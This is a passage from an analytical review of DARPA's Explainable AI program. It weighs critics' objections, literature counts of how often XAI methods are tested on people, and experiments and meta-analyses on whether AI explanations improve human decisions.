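Nirenburg and colleagues propose agents that reason mainly from stored knowledge and display the steps. In the paper's one demonstration, a simulated drone and ground vehicle search an apartment for lost keys while panels show how each robot has interpreted its instructions and what it plans to do next. The panels leave out anything that depends on machine learning, such as how the robots move. This is a sensible division of labour, but it avoids the problem DARPA wanted to solve, which was explaining the parts that a machine had learned.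 The paper reports no test of whether the panels helped anyone.

### Whether explanations help operators

DARPA designed the program for end users, but Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanation methods have mostly helped developers debug their models. This is their best-supported criticism of DARPA's approach. For instance, the toolkit's saliency package is aimed at data scientists and military testers, who may benefit a great deal from it but are not the analysts or drone operators DARPA had in mind.

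Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues on ethical grounds that explanations are worth more to the people who design and troubleshoot a system than to those who deploy it. An engineer who has to fix a strange new fault needs to know why it happened. A soldier who uses a weapon responsibly has to know when it will work and when it will not, but training can teach this without explaining why, just as handlers learn to work with animals in combat without understanding their brains. Wood therefore thinks the military should put more effort into training people and machines to work together.

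Wood also warns that explainability could become a formality. If commanders approve a system because it comes with explanations, they may put less effort into training its users. This is plausible, but Wood supports it with reasoning and analogies, so it remains a prediction about how military organisations would behave.

The argument is strongest when a weapon is used in the conditions its users trained for. In an unfamiliar situation, an operator who knows what a detector relies on may foresee a failure that training didn't cover. The program's prediction tasks tested this kind of foresight, and their mixed results support Wood's position more than the analogy with animals does.

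Wood also argues that many existing autonomous weapons need no such explanations because they use little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for instance, homes in on radar signals. Wood's case against explanations for soldiers in combat is weaker for DARPA's intelligence analyst, who has to judge each recommendation separately and often has time to ask why the software made it.

### Credit for building a field

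Outside writers are more generous about the program's influence. Wood writes that the growing visibility of explainable AI owes much to DARPA's projects. Chari and colleagues avoided the abbreviation "XAI" in 2020 because people had come to associate it with DARPA's program. Even Afroogh and colleagues credit the program with turning an older idea into a formal research enterprise.

These remarks support the managers' claim that the program acted as a catalyst, and they carry some weight because none of these writers was trying to promote DARPA. But they are passing comments in papers about other subjects, and none of the writers estimates how much research would have happened without the program. Afroogh and colleagues also credit the European Union's adoption of the GDPR, its data protection law, in the same year. They describe the law as establishing a right to an explanation of algorithmic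 decisions, which gave companies their own reason to invest.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that people generally attribute the term XAI to a DARPA project, but it traces research on explaining AI back to MYCIN in the 1970s. In the 1980s, Ryszard Michalski proposed that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in ordinary language, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to explain neural networks.

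A research field can be a more valuable product than software, because it trains people and outlasts any one method. But if DARPA deserves credit for the growth of explainable AI, it may also share responsibility for the field's faults, and Afroogh and colleagues treat the program's influence as part of the problem. The program's managers could reply that DARPA required teams to include experts on human-computer interaction and to run user studies, so researchers who published new methods without testing them on people were ignoring its example.

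### Arguments against the whole field

The central philosophical objection is that an explanation cannot be both faithful and easy to understand. Afroogh and colleagues develop it roughly as follows:

1. A large neural network's calculations are too complicated for a user to follow.
2. An explanation simple enough for the user has to leave out most of them.
3. What it leaves out may have affected the decision.
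4. An explanation that left out nothing would be as hard to understand as the network.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the files storing today's most advanced models take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. A one-paragraph explanation would therefore have to compress the model at least a billion times. They argue that a model simple enough to summarise this way would not have needed to be so large.

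The argument is convincing against complete explanations, but users rarely need one. "This detector relies on the aircraft's shadow" omits nearly everything about the model but may still be true and useful. The better objection is that partial explanations can fail where people most need them. Afroogh and colleagues point out that the simpler models used to explain complex ones tend to be less accurate in borderline cases. If a simple model matches the original on 950 of 1,000 decisions, and all 50 mismatches fall among the 100 hardest cases, it is 95% faithful overall but misdescribes half of the decisions that a user is likely to question.

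Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that explanations encourage people to look for general patterns and so overlook exceptions. This conflicts with Turek's lesson that explanations are particularly valuable for unusual cases. Both could be true of different explanations, since people may miss an exception when given a general rule but notice one when given an explanation of a single odd decision.

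Afroogh and colleagues would rely on experts to test and certify AI systems instead. They compare this to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. The comparison is reasonable when a system will be used in conditions like those it was tested in. Charles River's Amidar agent shows the danger when conditions change, but the researchers exposed its flaw by altering the game, which is itself a form of testing. The example is therefore at least as good an argument for more varied tests as for explanations.

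Other critics mainly worry about bad explanations. Martens and colleagues list seven ways an explanation can go wrong, with examples from credit scoring. An explanation may include a factor the model never used, or change when someone reruns the same method with a different random seed. It can also be true but selective. A bank might tell a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less, but not mention that she would have got it if she were a man.

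The Charles River team had not solved the problem of how to choose among many true counterfactuals, and that last example makes the problem more serious. A cooperative developer's poor choice might only confuse the user, but a company with something to hide could choose the explanation that protects it.

Martens and colleagues also complain that researchers' interests drive the field, rather than users' needs. *XAI is in trouble* (2024), by Rosina Weber and three co-authors, identifies four problems: disagreement about the field's scope, inconsistent definitions, doubtful motivations, and limited and inconsistent evaluation. Weber and her co-authors attribute these partly to AI researchers handling interdisciplinary work badly. This is compatible with the view of DARPA's managers, who thought their most effective teams were interdisciplinary, because an AI researcher who borrows a theory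 from a psychology textbook may use it worse than one who works with a psychologist every week.

The program ran many studies, but it is still open to the criticism about evaluation. Outsiders cannot easily compare its results because there are no common test problems or published ratings of the studies. The criticism about motivation is weaker, because DARPA began with particular military users and asked what they would need, although few of its experiments included them.

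In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas makes the complaint closest to the charge that the program had little lasting use. Srinivas helped organise a workshop on practical applications of explainable AI because researchers often claimed their methods would help in critical settings but rarely demonstrated it. The workshop asked for papers on applications but received few. One that stood out used explanations to improve solar cell manufacturing. This is one organiser's experience, and companies often have no reason to send their work to an academic workshop, but it suggests that weak uptake was a problem well beyond DARPA's program.

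Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger claim, that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". Their target is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal parts. They never mention DARPA or its program. Two of their examples do bear on methods its teams used:

- **Saliency maps.** They cite an experiment in which some maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the trained network with random values. Such maps cannot be showing what the network has learned. The result is a good reason to test any saliency method, but their illustration is Guided Backpropagation, which uses the network's internals. RISE depends only on the model's answers, so scrambling the model would normally change its maps.
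- **Labels for individual units.** They note that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. This is a serious difficulty for network dissection.

Even if both objections are right, much of the program is unaffected, including After-Action Review for AI and the use of examples to teach people about a classifier.

The critics agree more on the problems than on the solutions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explainable AI breaks the problem into pieces and so fails to show how a system works as a whole. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, which Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale down. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, doubt that "opening" the black box should be the goal, especially for users without technical training, and want researchers to focus on the people around the system.

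| Critics | What they judge | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Afroogh and colleagues | The program and the field, with evidence mostly about the field | Testing and certification by experts, among other changes |
| Chari and colleagues | The program's focus, briefly | Systems that record their sources and reasoning |
| Nirenburg and colleagues | The field, citing the program's documents | Agents that reason from stored knowledge |
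| Wood | Military uses of explanation, with credit to DARPA | Closer teamwork between people and machines |
| Martens and colleagues | The field | More attention to users, goals and context |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Mechanistic interpretability | Representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons |
| Kästner and Crook | The field | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Ehsan and Riedl | The field | Human-centred explanation |

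Several of these critics would benefit if funding moved towards their own work. Nirenburg and colleagues build the agents they recommend, and Hendrycks has used representation engineering in his research. Their objections may still be right, and DARPA's managers had a comparable interest in praising the program, but the critics' confidence in their alternatives needs as much scrutiny as their criticism.

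### How well the program's defences hold up

The most obvious defence of the program is that DARPA funds early research, much of which will never become a product. This fairly answers anyone who measures the program only by software downloads. Developers could also learn from its portfolio of methods without installing anything.

The program's own web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, listed it among a handful of programs expected to enable "third-wave" AI, meaning machines that understand their surroundings and build models to explain what they observe. The program did not get close to that. The defence that it was "early research" is weaker for the portfolio, which the managers never supported with a comparison of its methods. That defence would also apply equally well whether the program had succeeded or failed, so it is not evidence of either.

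A second defence is that the program published its own weak results. Oregon State, PARC, BBN and Charles River all described explanations that taught people little, and the psychology team questioned whether everyone wants explanations. Critics can use these findings because DARPA funded them. Well-documented failures can save other researchers years of work, so the findings support the program's value as research, but they also strengthen the case against the explanations it tested.

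Official bodies have added little to the debate. DOT&E's 2022 entry on the program restates its aims but does not evaluate it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* urges the government to fund interpretability research through DARPA and other agencies. It does not mention that DARPA had already run a four-year program on explanation. The omission might mean that the program made little impression on newer interpretability researchers, or the author might only have lacked space.

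DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research guide written with guidance from the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes interpretability one of three priorities. DARPA writes that many current methods offer "only correlational insight", such as that a feature mattered, and that interpretability methods do not yet scale. It also warns that automated explanations could be fluent but unfaithful and lead people to trust a system too much.

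Some of the new goals closely resemble those of 2016, including explanations suited to different users, help in anticipating failures, and tests based on realistic missions. The section on interpretability does not mention the earlier program, so it is not an admission that the program failed. The technology has also changed a great deal, and one question in the guide is how to trace an agent that sets goals, uses software tools and updates its memory over a long series of steps. Still, DARPA would have little need to ask again for explanations that operators can use if its first program had produced a general solution.

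## Independent experiments and literature counts

Most critics of explainable AI argue from principle, but other researchers have counted papers and run experiments that bear on the program's lessons. None of the work below came from DARPA's teams.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

The managers wanted sound user studies to become a normal part of research on explanation. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory concluded that such studies are still extremely rare. The Defense Department funded their count of papers.

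Over three months, they and a librarian developed searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers. The count had three steps:

1. They searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for words like "explainable" and "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". This produced 18,254 papers, including preprints.
2. They kept the papers that also had a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback" in the title or abstract. That left 253.
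3. Three people scored each of the 253. A paper counted if its researchers had tested their method on people. Sixteen papers were off topic, and 128 of the other 237 counted.

> share tested on people = 128 ÷ 18,254 ≈ 0.7%

This figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for such experiments, so step 2 would have excluded a paper whose abstract mentioned only a user study. Suh and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, or about 60, had tested a method with users. That is nearly half as many as Suh and colleagues found in the entire field. Their total of 18,254 also includes some papers that may not need a user study, such as those that use explanation methods to study a natural process.

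Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a test on people. The psychology team's literature search found about the same share. A figure between 7% and 20% seems more believable than 0.7%, but most papers on explanation would still include no such test.

Some of the 128 tests were also poor. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants. In many, the researchers only asked people whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

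The managers' hope had therefore not come true by 2025. But the count isn't broken down by year, so it cannot show whether testing became more common after the program. It also covers the whole field, and DARPA's teams did run user studies. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, found that papers on how people make decisions with AI were increasing quickly, but experiments with people were still a small fraction of the work at AI conferences. The number of experiments can keep growing while their share stays small if researchers publish new methods faster than anyone tests them.

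### Factory workers and radiologists

The best independent evidence that explanations can help comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They ran two preregistered experiments in which professionals did realistic tasks from their own work. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

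The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group saw the AI's score for each image, from 0 to 100. The other saw the same score and a heatmap, a type of saliency map, showing where the AI had found a possible problem. Because the scores were identical, any reliable difference between the groups came from the heatmap. The main measure was balanced accuracy:

> balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty items identified + share of sound items identified)

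This prevents someone from scoring well by approving everything when faults are rare.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory result fits Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Heatmaps raised the share of correct decisions by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and by more than 10 when it was wrong. Workers with and without heatmaps both took about five seconds per image.

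By contrast, the radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct answers when they had heatmaps but overruled fewer of its mistakes. The main results include no significance test for the drop in overruled mistakes, so it may be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign of the benefit that Turek's lesson would predict.

The radiologists could do better overall because the AI was usually right. In a yes-or-no task, a person's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

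> accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × share of those accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of those overruled)

If the AI were right 80% of the time, the radiologists' rates would give an accuracy of about 76% with heatmaps and 69% without. Heatmaps would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. An explanation can therefore improve people's decisions on average while making the AI's errors harder to catch, which fails DARPA's standard of appropriate trust.

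### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Other researchers have also found that explanations can make people more likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions. Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) tested people on law school admission questions and on judging the sentiment of book and beer reviews. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues cite it as evidence of this effect in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022).

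They cite van der Waa and colleagues' study of diabetes decisions for the same finding. Yet of the studies they compared, that one also showed the largest improvement from adding explanations to an AI's advice. As with the radiologists, the two results are compatible because accepting more of an AI's answers usually improves decisions if most of those answers are right.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared the decisions of people given no AI help, an AI's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. The tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and the explanations were decision rules. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations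 did not significantly change that. These results do not rule out an effect of the explanations.

Language models have made fluent explanations easy to produce. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions made more accurate decisions than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade. This comparison was exploratory, but it is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds.

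In the Rutgers experiment with everyday photographs, by contrast, explanations made people more sceptical of the AI. Participants only had to guess the AI's answer for pictures they could easily judge themselves, whereas the radiologists had to make a difficult diagnosis. It seems that explanations can push people towards or away from an AI's answer, depending partly on how sure they already are of their own.

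### The average effect

Meta-analyses combine many experiments to estimate an average effect. Because the experiments measure performance differently, researchers convert the results to a common scale:

> effect size = (average score with help − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Schemmer and colleagues found that people with an explained AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.59, but this includes the benefit of the AI's answer. Compared with unexplained AI, explained AI had an effect size of only 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. For a developer, that range matters more than the average, because an explanation could do substantial good or harm.

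That analysis had only 11 comparisons of explained and unexplained AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) had more data, with 7,706 participants for the same comparison. Explanations again added only a small benefit. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average may be an overestimate. The type of explanation, such as counterfactuals or examples, made no significant difference.

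Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The gain over people alone was 0.62 when the AI gave explanations and 0.65 when it didn't. They suggest that others may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how to divide a task between the person and the AI.

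The same three researchers found a different result for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers and found that the gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The change may be real, since a chatbot can give reasons in plain language that people can use directly in their work. But AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. They also made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory.

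Both of their analyses are also weak on this question because they mostly compare experiments that used explanations with different experiments that did not, and the tasks and participants may have differed too. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag compared AI with and without explanations more directly. Their results are the better guide for the kinds of systems DARPA funded, and they suggest that the average benefit of explanations is small.

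### Task, baseline and expertise

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In the factory, heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points compared with using the AI without explanations. But the AI alone scored 95.6%, and workers with heatmaps beat it by less than one point. Heatmaps would be very useful to a company that already had people checking the AI's results, but might not be to one deciding whether it needed people at all.

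Whether an explanation helps depends on the task, because it has to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of a text, and the explanations helped little because they offered hardly any useful information that people lacked.

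This is the closest the independent evidence comes to supporting Turek's lesson that a task must be hard enough for explanations to help. People are bad at spotting fake hotel reviews. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, they got only 55% right without help. But an explanation can be useless even when the task is hard, and none of these studies varied a task's difficulty to see how the effect of explanations changed.

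How easily people can check an explanation may also matter. A factory worker could compare the highlighted part of a product with a reference image of a faultless one, and would often see at once that nothing was wrong. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still had to decide whether it was a lesion. This difference could explain why heatmaps helped only the factory workers catch the AI's mistakes, though Senoner and colleagues did not test this.

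Expertise affects how well people combine their own judgment with an AI's. The experiment with hotel reviews also included bird photographs, and in some cases participants saw a description of how accurate the AI was on similar items.

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people improved on its performance only with birds, which they were better at identifying. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This could help explain the factory result, but the radiologists' results show that professional training does not guarantee good decisions about when to trust the AI.

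The effect of expertise also affects how to interpret the program's own evidence, because most of its participants worked online. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, gained less from AI than others did. If the same is true of explanations, the program's online studies may have underestimated how much explanations would help analysts or drone operators. This is only a possibility, because the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between crowdworkers and others.

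Few experiments show how people's use of AI changes as they learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. Without feedback, people may not find out which of the AI's answers were wrong, so they have little chance to learn when an explanation is misleading.

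### The program's lessons compared with independent evidence

The table covers Turek's six lessons and the managers' hope for better testing.

| Claimed lesson | Independent support | Independent contradiction | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users prefer AI that explains its decisions | None in these studies | None in these studies | Preference, since the studies focused on decisions |
| Explanations help only if the task is hard enough | Indirect: they helped with fake hotel reviews but did little for judging sentiment | None in these studies | The same task at different levels of difficulty |
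| Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases | Factory workers caught more of the AI's mistakes | Radiologists caught no more; in other studies, people followed wrong advice more easily | Unusual cases |
| The effort of interpreting an explanation can hurt performance | None in these studies | Weak: heatmaps did not slow factory workers down | Mental effort itself |
| Measures can change over time | None in these studies | None in these studies | The same users over weeks or months |
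| Letting users give advice raises trust more than explanations alone | None in these studies | None in these studies | Advice compared with explanations |
| Sound user studies should become normal | Research on how people make decisions with AI is growing | Most papers on explanation still include no test on people | Whether the program made such tests more common |
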